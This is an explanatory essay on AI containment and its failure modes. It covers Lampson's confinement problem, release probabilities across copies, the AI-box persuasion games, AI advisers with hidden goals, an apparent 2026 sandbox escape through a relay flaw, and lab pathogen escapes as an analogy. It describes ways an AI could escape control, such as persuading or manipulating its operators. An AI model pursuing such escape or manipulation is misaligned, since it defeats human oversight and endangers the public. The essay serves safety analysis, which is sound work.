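# Containment of advanced AI systems and its failure through operators, leaks and copies

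## What containment means and what it depends on

Containment of an AI system means technical and organisational limits on what the system can reach and affect. For example, developers may test how well a new model can attack computers by running it on machines without an internet connection, or keep its files on servers that only a few employees can open. Older texts call this "confinement" or "boxing". Containment lets people study or use a system whose behaviour nobody can yet vouch for, without exposing the outside world to it.

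A release is any event that puts a contained system, or a copy of it, beyond these limits. The system may break out by itself, a thief may take its files, someone may misconfigure a machine, or the owner may choose to let it out. Whether a release happens depends partly on the operators, meaning everyone whose choices keep the system contained, including developers, evaluators, contractors and security officers. It also depends on the number of copies, since each one needs guarding.

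### What a model is and where it runs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. To run the model, a server loads the weights into its chips' memory and uses them to calculate an output from an input. For the largest models, the file reaches terabytes, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who obtains the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. They still need hardware and the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but they may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

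Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A late checkpoint can be almost as capable as the finished model. A copy is any stored set of the weights, whether on the training cluster, in a backup or in a cloud company's data centre. An instance is one running session of the model. A single copy can serve thousands of instances, and ending an instance does not affect the copy.

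An agent is an instance that uses tools and takes many steps by itself towards a goal. The model alone only produces text, and *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes how a program turns that text into action. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, runs the tool named in the model's answer, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats this until the model answers in plain text. The program often runs on a different machine from the weights. In Alhindi's test system, for example, the agents reached an OpenAI model over the network. An agent that breaks out of such a machine does not take its weights with it and stops working if the developer cuts the connection to the model, whereas a thief who has the weights does not need that connection.

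A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a program can use only the files, processor time and connections that the operators allow. Software underneath blocks attempts to reach anything else. Outbound traffic, the data that leaves the sandbox, needs particular care because stolen files and attacks on other machines both travel that way. Alhindi observes that each limit is only as strong as the code that enforces it. Today this code includes a whole operating system kernel (the core that controls access to the hardware), the software that manages the sandboxes and the programs that relay network traffic, which together are too much to verify. In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of a test environment through a flaw in the relay that was its only link to the outside.

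### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on the problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. The service has to do its work and its owner has to receive a bill, but the owner must not learn the data. Lampson listed ways the service could still leak it. The service might save the data in a file that its owner can read, or keep it in memory until the owner next calls. It might encode the data in the amount of the bill. It might also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read the changes in speed as a signal. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning a channel that was not intended to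 carry information.

Lampson's remedies start from a program that keeps no memory between calls. Such a program cannot leak if it also calls no other program, but Lampson thought this total isolation "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can carry signals. He therefore let a confined program call others if each is either confined too or trusted. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, has to be trusted because nothing can confine it. For the bill and the covert channels, he proposed "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into them. The customer works out the bill, and the service may refuse the job. The supervisor makes the program keep to the customer's terms, slowing it down if necessary. A customer who finds this too expensive can settle for a limit on how much a covert channel carries. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing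 the covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

These rules fit an AI agent badly. Lampson worried about data getting out, but an agent can also act on other machines, and its own weights are among the things that must stay in. A rule against memory would stop an agent from doing long tasks, because it needs to carry results from one step to the next. Isolation would be nearly as limiting. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents on developers' computers, notes that agents legitimately need to reach model providers, software libraries and documentation sites, while the sandbox has to block transfers to an attacker's machine. Masking fails because, although a customer can calculate a bill in advance, nobody can do the same for the program or scientific result they are using the agent to produce. Asking an agent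 to invent a new technology also gives it a rich channel of influence, as *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that with capable agents, a cap on how much information leaks no longer caps the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to pick out the most damaging part of a customer's record to leak, but an agent that can reason about its recipient may do so. For example, it takes only one bit to reveal whether a person is likely to default on a loan. He grants that a cap still limits the harm when that harm is spread over many bits. Model weights are presumably such a case, since a thief needs most of a file that may be terabytes in size. At a kilobyte a second, one terabyte takes about 32 years to transfer. A strict cap on outbound traffic can therefore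 protect the weights and still let a damaging secret through.

In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has applied Lampson's rules to AI, considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely. He hopes confinement will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

### How containment differs from alignment

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, while containment concerns what it is able to do, whatever it tries. Success at one does not make the other unnecessary. A model that behaves well on its developer's servers may still do harm if its weights are stolen, because whoever has them can run it without restrictions or monitoring.

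Containment cannot prevent a wrong action that falls within the limits. Alhindi built a team of agents for a small firm's accounts office, in which one agent could only approve payments and another could only make them. The kernel stopped each agent from doing the other's job, but it could not stop the approving agent from approving a false invoice. People can also give a contained system power by acting on its advice without checking it. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes this as an AI that remains contained but ends up effectively in control. He thinks a cautious design might combine some internal motivation to stay contained with several external safeguards.

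Misuse filters, which are separate from the sandbox, are programs that block dangerous requests and actions in released models. Testers often switch them off to measure a model's full abilities, and the sandbox must then contain the model without them.

### What operators have to do

Lampson's scheme depended on an unconfined supervisor that everyone had to trust. The operators of a contained AI system are in the same position.

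Operators have to configure the limits, which is hard to do tightly when nobody knows beforehand what a task will require. Alhindi notes that agents usually get more access than any one task needs. Operators also have to check that the machines match the plan, because a forgotten connection won't appear in the sandbox's documentation. While the system runs, they have to watch it and be able to stop it. They also have to refuse requests for wider access, whether these come from a colleague in a hurry, a paying customer or the system itself.

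Containment also depends on builders wanting to confine their systems, as Sotala points out, and some may let a system out on purpose, for reasons that range from profit to desperation. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the idea of keeping advanced AI in a box "rather quaint" now that laboratories make every effort to connect their systems to the internet. For such systems, containment means deciding which connections to allow and who monitors them.

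### Three ways to count copies

Even excellent operators can protect only the copies they know about. "Number of copies" can mean three different things, and each raises its own problem.

**Stored weights.** Someone could steal a model's weights from any backup, checkpoint or data centre that holds them. One theft is enough to end containment, because the thief can easily duplicate the file and the developer cannot recall the copies. RAND's security advice excludes models that their developers have already published, because securing particular copies of a public model has no value.

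**Running instances** matter because something can go wrong in each agent session, even if all of them use the same well-guarded file. Instances can also affect one another. In Alhindi's accounts office, an instruction hidden in a supplier's email could pass from the agent that read it to the next, and then to others. Each agent had few permissions, but together they had access to much more than any one of them.

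Other developers can build similar systems without copying any files. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the know-how behind advanced models is in code, documents and people's heads, and a few lines of code or a short conversation can convey some of it. In *AI risk model*, Sotala (2016) points out that the more AI projects there are, the more likely containment is to fail in at least one, even if nobody is deliberately careless. He adds that successful containment may increase the number of projects, because others have time to catch up while the first system is contained.

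### The chance of at least one release

A short calculation shows how much the number of copies matters. Suppose that each copy has a probability p of getting out in a given year. It then stays contained with probability 1 − p. If the copies are independent, so that the fate of one tells us nothing about the others, the probability that all n of them stay contained is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. At least one release happens in all remaining cases:

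P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1% a year, the formula gives about 9.5% for 100 copies and about 63% for 1,000. The figures in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

| Copies | p = 1% a year | p = 0.1% a year | p = 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

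When the result is small, it is close to n times p, so ten times as many copies carry roughly ten times the risk. Years count in the same way, so a hundred copies over ten years carry the same risk as a thousand copies over one year. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) applies the exact formula to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

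For running instances, p would be the chance of failure per session, which may be tiny, but n, the number of sessions, can be enormous. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million sessions is again about 63%.

Real copies also differ in how well their operators guard them, and the worst-guarded copy can add more risk than all the others combined. If 99 copies each have a 0.01% chance of containment failure and one forgotten backup has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 5.9%, with most of that risk coming from the backup. The developer would gain much more from finding the backup than from improving security for the other 99.

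### Why copies do not fail independently

The formula's weak point is its assumption that sandboxes are independent. A developer's sandboxes usually run the same software, from the same template, under the same few administrators, so one flaw can open all of them at once.

In the extreme case, every copy fails together or not at all. The chance of any release is then 0.1% a year for a thousand copies, the same as for one and far below the 63% for a thousand independent copies. The average number of releases is still one a year. Independent copies produce none, one or two releases in most years, while copies that fail together produce none for centuries on average and then a thousand at once. Which is worse depends on what gets out. For stored weights, the chance of any release matters most, because the first release causes most of the damage. For agents, the number released at once also matters,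 because a thousand loose at the same moment are much harder to deal with than one.

Actual systems lie in between. If q is the yearly chance of a fault that opens containment for every copy, and p now covers only the faults peculiar to one copy, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. The total chance cannot fall below q, however well the operators guard each copy. Estimates that mishandle such connections can be badly wrong. Klotz and Sylvester quote a US National Research Council committee that criticized an official estimate of a laboratory's risk partly for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

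Uniformity does let operators who find a flaw in one sandbox fix all of them with the same correction, as long as they find it before an attacker or an agent does and install the correction everywhere. Other developers benefit only if someone tells them about it, and the correction does not affect model weights that outsiders already have.

### Layers of defence

Surrounding a copy with several layers of safeguards makes a successful attack less likely. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of each layer's probability of missing it. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together let through one in a thousand. If each copy faces one serious attempt a year, its annual risk is 0.1%, as in the example above. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would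 lower the annual risk of at least one failure among a thousand copies from 63% to 9.5%. If an operator instead switched off one of the three layers on every copy, that risk would rise to nearly 100%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of combining protections depends on their failing independently. The paper is about alignment techniques, but the same arithmetic applies to containment. If ten protections each fail with probability 0.1, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, the probability that all ten fail is still 0.1, ten times that of a single protection that fails one time in a hundred. The paper uses the "Swiss cheese" picture from accident research, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when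 the holes line up.

Sandbox layers can share a weakness, for example if they all run on one kernel or if one administrator's password unlocks them all. If a shared weakness has a 1% chance of letting a copy's escape attempt through, adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring the risk for that copy below 1%.

AI can itself be the weakness that layers of containment share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that generative models write, defend and test. When models with the same origins do all three jobs, the builder tends to introduce flaws that the defender misses and the tester doesn't look for. A developer who uses one family of models to write, review and attack a sandbox may therefore get little more protection from these three layers than from one.

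## The AI-box experiments and the decision to let a system out

Containment can fail even without technical faults, because the operators can let the AI out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, began testing whether conversation alone could persuade someone to do this. People had told him that a very capable AI would be safe on sealed hardware with one text channel to its programmers, since the programmers could always refuse to release it. He replied that "humans are not secure". He offered to play the AI while a doubter played the "gatekeeper", and to pay the doubter $10 if he could not persuade them to let him out.

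### Rules and results

In these AI-box experiments, the two players exchange text messages in private for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count. The AI player may lie and may decide the facts of the story, including the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs, but must not use real-world bribes or threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none and can break character. Afterwards, both players publish only the outcome unless they agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky wrote these rules down after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum.

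Eliezer Yudkowsky won his first two AI-box games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and against David McFadzean that July with $20. After people began offering him thousands of dollars for a win, he played three more. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked what losing did to him.

Others took up the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, Tuxedage reported that, playing as the AI, he had beaten a gatekeeper called SoundLogic after an earlier loss. The second win in the title came from a game he played as gatekeeper. His *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes two further games, against gatekeepers who had bid the most for the chance to play. He was to receive $300 for playing and $750 if he won. He lost both, one after two and a half hours and the other after five. He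 gives his record as three wins and three losses, which includes his games as gatekeeper; as the AI he won one game in four.

Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game. Datawitch had been certain of winning but gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake.

### What the games can and cannot show

One honest win for the AI player is enough to disprove the claim that text cannot persuade anyone who has firmly decided to refuse. We cannot infer from the games how often real operators would give in. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

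He kept the conversations secret because anyone who read a winning argument could say that it would not have worked on them, and would learn nothing about the arguments that might. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A reader of Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or might have wanted to publicise the danger of AI. The same reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the conversation and answer a few such questions in public. Something similar happened in two of Tuxedage's games. One person read the SoundLogic conversation and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and a former opponent did the same for the game with an anonymous gatekeeper. These checks make it unlikely that the two games were made up, but they do not show whether the AI player's approach would work on a trained security officer.

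The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. Tuxedage's opponents were willing to pay hundreds of dollars for the experience, and were presumably curious about how it felt to lose. Gatekeepers who simply say no for two hours are also less likely to report their games, because they have little to write about. One of Datawitch's readers had won this way and wondered how many similar games had gone unreported.

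Several readers attributed the gatekeepers' losses to low stakes, and two offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get them to open the box. Yudkowsky's record fits this explanation, because he won at $10 and $20 and lost two of his three games for larger sums. But he played only five games, and the stakes were not the only difference between them. His later opponents seemed to him more curious than convinced that they could keep the box closed.

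Having a human play the AI biases the result in both directions. A future AI might argue far better than any person and would have much more than an afternoon to do it. But a gatekeeper in the game knows that agreeing to let the AI out will harm nobody. A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose by giving in, and possibly more to gain, since a real system might have a cure for a disease that a human player can only pretend to offer.

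The rules also give the gatekeeper sole power over release, which real operators rarely have. Yudkowsky observes that if security is lax, an AI could get out by persuading a night janitor who has a phone. In 2026 an AI agent tried to win over the maintainer of a software project, who did not work for the agent's developer.

The players' forecasts may be the most useful part of the record. Alexei, one of Tuxedage's opponents, gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning before their game. Alexei won, but said he had come close to losing several times. He concluded that failing to think of an argument that would persuade him had been a terrible way to estimate how persuadable he was. Operators who are sure they would never let a system out may be making the same mistake.

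### Systems that only answer questions

A gatekeeper does not lose the game by accepting a complicated blueprint from the AI, even if a real AI could use the finished machine to escape. With real systems, this route may matter more than an open request for release. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

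Containment is difficult because an answer is useful only if it changes what somebody does. A system that nobody observes is perfectly contained but has no value. Once people read its output, it influences the outside world through them, and they are often the same people who can give it more access. If the system knows enough about human psychology and has a goal that release would serve, it can choose answers that make release more likely. It could do this without asking for anything, for example by giving excellent advice for months until a direct connection seems like the obvious next step.

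To prevent this, operators would have to control what goes into the system as well as what comes out, and withhold anything that would teach it about people. It is too late to take that precaution with today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

Defenders of the proposal reply that operators can make the channel much narrower than a free conversation. If the system may only answer yes or no, twenty answers allow about a million (2^20) different sequences, which is far too few for a speech tailored to the reader. But a single wrong "yes" can still do damage if the question was whether a drug is safe. The restriction also rules out many of the tasks people would want the system to do, such as writing a program or explaining a proof.

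Another design removes the system's reason to influence its reader. The system is scored only on a few questions, chosen at random, whose answers nobody sees until the facts are known. A simple program then compares each answer with the facts and gives the score. Manipulating a reader cannot raise the score, because nobody reads these answers before they are scored. The design works for questions whose answers can be checked later, such as next month's price of copper. It also assumes that training has produced a system that tries only to maximize its score on the current question, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

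Operators can also require several people to agree to a release, which works like adding layers of defence. If three independent gatekeepers each have a 10% chance of giving in, the chance of release is 0.1% when all must consent and 2.8% when a majority must. If any one of them can open the container alone, the chance is 27%, so adding gatekeepers under that rule increases the risk. Like layers of defence, gatekeepers can share a weakness, since an argument that convinces one may convince colleagues with the same training and hopes for the project. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers, including a version in which the AI could talk to each member in secret, but left it to others to try.

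The games give some support for keeping sessions short. Datawitch gave in well after the two-hour minimum and would have won by leaving then. Alexei left promptly, and Tuxedage thought he would probably have won with more time. A time limit helps less if the conversations continue day after day, because the risk grows with the number of sessions, as it does with the number of copies.

### Why people might release a system by choice

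All these precautions assume that the operators want to keep the system in. Sotala gives four reasons why they might not.

The first reason to let a system out is profit, reinforced by competition. A company that lets an AI run parts of its business may save money and react faster than its rivals, who then have to follow. Sotala expects large, established companies to hesitate because a malfunction could ruin them, but he expects start-ups to take the risk. Even heavy losses may not deter companies. He notes that firms kept using automated share trading after a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Armies face similar pressure. Operators of some missile defence systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

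People may also come to think that confinement wrongs the system. Sotala suggests that designers might see an AI as something like their child, even if they knew that it could not suffer. Something similar happened in 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, was sentient. He had become convinced of this after Google asked him to check whether the model used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, describes the model as having persuaded him inadvertently. LaMDA was much weaker than current models and nobody had instructed it to persuade Lemoine, yet it changed the mind of an employee whose job was to examine it. He did not release the model, so the case shows that an operator's loyalties can shift but not how far he would have gone.

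Customers' attachment to a system can also affect a developer's decisions. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying users. GPT-4o was already a public product, so restoring it did not breach containment, but the reversal suggests that a developer may find it hard to withdraw a system that people have grown fond of.

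Operators may also release a system because they believe it is safe, either because it seems too weak to do harm or because they think they have given it the right values. They may be correct. Models usually reach the public this way, and staff at AI companies act as gatekeepers whenever they read a model's output and decide whether to approve it. If the tests miss a danger, an unsafe system can be released without anyone arguing for it.

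Sotala's remaining reason is desperation. Someone who is dying, or a government that is losing a war, might free a dangerous system for a small chance of rescue. This would even be rational for a person who values their own survival above everything else. A safeguard that relies on the operators' good sense is weakest in this situation, because they may fully understand the danger and accept it.

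If people follow a contained system's advice without checking it, the system can act through them without being released. Sotala argues that people stop checking after enough good advice, either because they lack time or because following the machine protects them from blame. His example is a robot that detects snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where it points, giving the robot its own gun would change very little.

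An experiment gives some idea of how readily people follow such advice. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions after talking to an AI adviser, which in some cases had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker of two candidates or give a program access to all their personal files. Participants made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time, a figure that includes anyone who would have made the same choice unaided. When a second, weaker model followed the conversation and could warn them privately, the figure fell to 30.4%. The warnings also made people somewhat less likely to accept honest advice.

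### How far AI persuades people

Most other experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions, which people can change without losing anything. Unlike the box games, though, they allow a comparison between AI systems and skilled humans doing the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters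 did.

The next experiment bears on the case for narrow channels. The AI systems had been writing replies of almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held them to the debaters' averages of about 55 words and a minute and a half per reply, they no longer outperformed the same debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Limits on length and speed therefore made a large difference, but operators would still face a system that could match a champion debater.

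*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested how well an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could persuade people taking a quiz for money. The model was more persuasive than humans whom the researchers paid to persuade, whether it argued for correct or wrong answers, and so it raised or lowered what the quiz takers earned. People followed it less over repeated rounds, once they had seen that it was unreliable. An operator would have this protection only if the system had already given bad advice and someone had noticed, so it would not help against a system that behaved well until it asked to be let out.

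Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom talked to an AI for about seven minutes about a real petition. To sign it, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If release decisions work in the same way, an operator who already partly wants to let the system out is a greater concern than a sceptic. However, signing a petition is a small step and doesn't involve breaking a security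 rule.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, over eight weeks, it quietly argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that one openly persuasive conversation achieved in another group. The main obstacle was a lack of openings, since the persuasive chatbot never mentioned the subject to 40% of the people who had it. This is a further argument for restricting an operator's questions, because a system asked only about chemistry has very few openings to argue for its release, whereas a gatekeeper whose task is to discuss release provides one in every session.

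Persuasion also fades, so operators might protect themselves by waiting before they act. In the study with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that spoke well of social media still had about 60% of its original effect three weeks later. A delay of a few weeks would therefore remove only part of the effect, though it would also give colleagues who had never spoken to the system time to examine its case.

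## Escapes of pathogens from laboratories

Operators can accidentally release something they are trying to contain. Biological laboratories have the longest record of such accidents because they have contained pathogens (microbes that cause disease) for more than a century. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to infections in the community and 29 to deaths. Writers on AI risk compare leaks of AI systems to accidents of this kind. For example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts an accidental leak of an AI system in the same category as organisational disasters such as Chernobyl.

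### Graded safety levels

Laboratories match their precautions to the danger. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes four risk groups of pathogens. Those in group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in group 4 are often lethal and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories have biosafety levels from BSL-1 to BSL-4, which has the strictest isolation. A BSL-3 laboratory is separate from other work, and people enter it through an airlock. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside so that air flows inwards through any gap, and HEPA filters trap very fine particles in the air that leaves. The level required depends on both the pathogen's risk group and what people do with it.

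Enforcement varies widely. Of the 34 African countries that report a BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety laws or compulsory training. Garbuglia and colleagues note that no complete international register of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories exists. One count found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries and 110 BSL-4 laboratories, but other counts found 69 or 43 BSL-4 laboratories.

Higher containment levels do seem to help. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analysed 1,126 incidents and found that deaths and outbreaks were less likely at facilities with higher containment, after allowing for other factors. This finding is about how severe incidents are and does not show how often they happen.

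### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

A Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk produced anthrax, a bacterium whose spores can kill people who inhale them. A filter in the exhaust vent kept the spores inside. According to Dhawan and colleagues, someone removed a clogged filter in early April 1979 and nobody replaced it, so the vent released spores outdoors for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) attributes the mistake to a miscommunication about a filter that staff had taken out for cleaning. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance.

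The escape became apparent when workers at a nearby ceramics plant fell ill and patients from several towns filled the hospitals. Senior officers heard about the accident, but city officials and the defence ministry in Moscow did not. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the death toll remains in dispute. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only in 1992.

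The outbreak ended mainly because anthrax almost never spreads from person to person. Most victims had lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant, and some fell ill more than a month after the release. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) includes anthrax among the agents whose biology limits the damage from an accidental release.

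### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox in 1978, after the disease had stopped spreading naturally. She worked one floor above a laboratory that handled the virus and, according to Manheim and Lewis, seems never to have crossed the barrier between it and the rest of the building. Investigators in an official inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a court later acquitted the university of safety offences. The route is still uncertain, so nobody can say with confidence which act or omission led to her death.

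Hospital doctors recognised the disease about two weeks after she fell ill. Health officials then traced, vaccinated and isolated the people she had met. Her mother also caught smallpox but recovered, and no one else was infected. Officials contained the outbreak without knowing how the virus had got out, but they relied on an existing vaccine.

### SARS in three cities, 2003 and 2004

SARS is a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus. The 2003 epidemic had ended by that summer, but Dhawan and colleagues describe later infections caused by laboratories in three cities.

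In August 2003, a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS in a BSL-3 laboratory while working on West Nile virus. The SARS coronavirus had contaminated the West Nile samples. The infection was discovered because the student fell ill. Investigators found that the student had received too little training and that the laboratory had poor records, defective equipment and problems with its air filters. Of the student's 84 contacts, 25 quarantined at home, and none caught the disease.

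In Taipei that December, a military scientist in a BSL-4 laboratory found a leaking bag of waste. He was in a hurry to travel to a conference, so he cleaned up without disinfecting the spill properly or wearing the right protective equipment, and then flew to Singapore. His case was also discovered because he fell ill. Officials quarantined 74 or 95 people, depending on the account, and again nobody else became infected. The laboratory had the highest safety level, but this gave little protection because he ignored its procedures.

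The Beijing escape spread further. The National Institute of Virology had a BSL-3 laboratory for SARS, but the virus reached people who worked outside it. According to official reports, a doctoral student failed to kill the virus in a sample and contaminated the electron microscope room. Nobody had verified that the solution the institute used to kill the virus worked. That student and another were in hospital by February 2004. In March, a third student, who did not work with SARS, fell ill. Nobody knows how she caught it. She travelled home by train while ill. Her mother caught the disease while nursing her and died. A hospital nurse also caught it and infected five more people.

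The nurse's illness alerted the authorities in April, and they quarantined 747 people. This ended the outbreak after 11 infections, one of them in another researcher at the institute. The authorities learned of the two February cases only in May, through antibody tests. If the institute had investigated those cases at once, it might have prevented the rest.

*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) points out that an infected worker can carry a pathogen past every physical barrier. One remedy is to test staff routinely. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated the spread of a virus like early COVID-19 from one laboratory worker. Without routine tests, at least 50 people became infected in 42% of the simulations. Weekly tests lowered that share to between 20% and 30%, depending on how accurate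 the tests were and how quickly infected people isolated. The model does not include false alarms, which might make laboratories reluctant to test so often.

### Human error and missing reports

Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, attribute most laboratory accidents to avoidable human error. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals and media reports and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal. They attributed 69.3% of these to procedural errors, such as mishandling samples or working without proper training.

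That percentage depends heavily on one pathogen. A common type of Salmonella, which caused a large outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories, accounts for 150 of the roughly 214 procedural errors. Without it, the share falls to about 41%. But Blacksell and colleagues count needle injuries and spills separately, although these usually begin with a mistake. Adding them to the original figure raises the share due to human error to about 84%.

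Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes of pathogens. They attribute ten to procedural errors and one to an engineering failure, and give no cause for the other five. The engineering failure was a leak of foot-and-mouth virus from a damaged drain at Pirbright, England, in 2007. Even in that case, people had known about the damage and had not repaired it, according to Dhawan and colleagues.

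Canada has more complete data because its licensed laboratories must report exposures to dangerous pathogens. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) count 71 confirmed exposures in 2024, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences, with only one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The laboratories cited human factors in 62% of the exposures. Human error was often only part of the explanation, since the laboratories gave more than two causes per exposure on average and a third of the exposures involved equipment problems.

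In most countries, many incidents never become public because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear embarrassment. Manheim and Lewis collected 71 accidental and deliberate events involving high-risk pathogens from 1975 to 2016. An earlier search of the medical literature had found only three of them. Many of the American cases are public only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested the records. Manheim and Lewis do not calculate what share of the events human error caused, and they cite a review that found no obvious direct cause for most laboratory infections.

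Totals also depend on how widely researchers search. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections for 2000 to 2024, more than twice the number in Blacksell and colleagues' review, which covered three fewer years. All these totals are minimums. Missing reports could make the share attributed to human error too high or too low, since people may hide their own mistakes but may also overlook infections that follow no obvious accident.

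### From a yearly rate to the chance of an escape

Klotz and Sylvester based their escape rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year on four undetected or unreported infections in American BSL-3 laboratories between 2004 and 2010. They count each infection as an escape because the infected person leaves the building. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated during those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so four escapes give a rate of about 0.2%. They consider this rate too low because the 292 include laboratories at other safety levels.

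The result also depends on which events count. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports of releases in the United States for the same years. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. Dividing all 11 by the same 2,044 laboratory-years gives a rate of 0.54% per laboratory per year.

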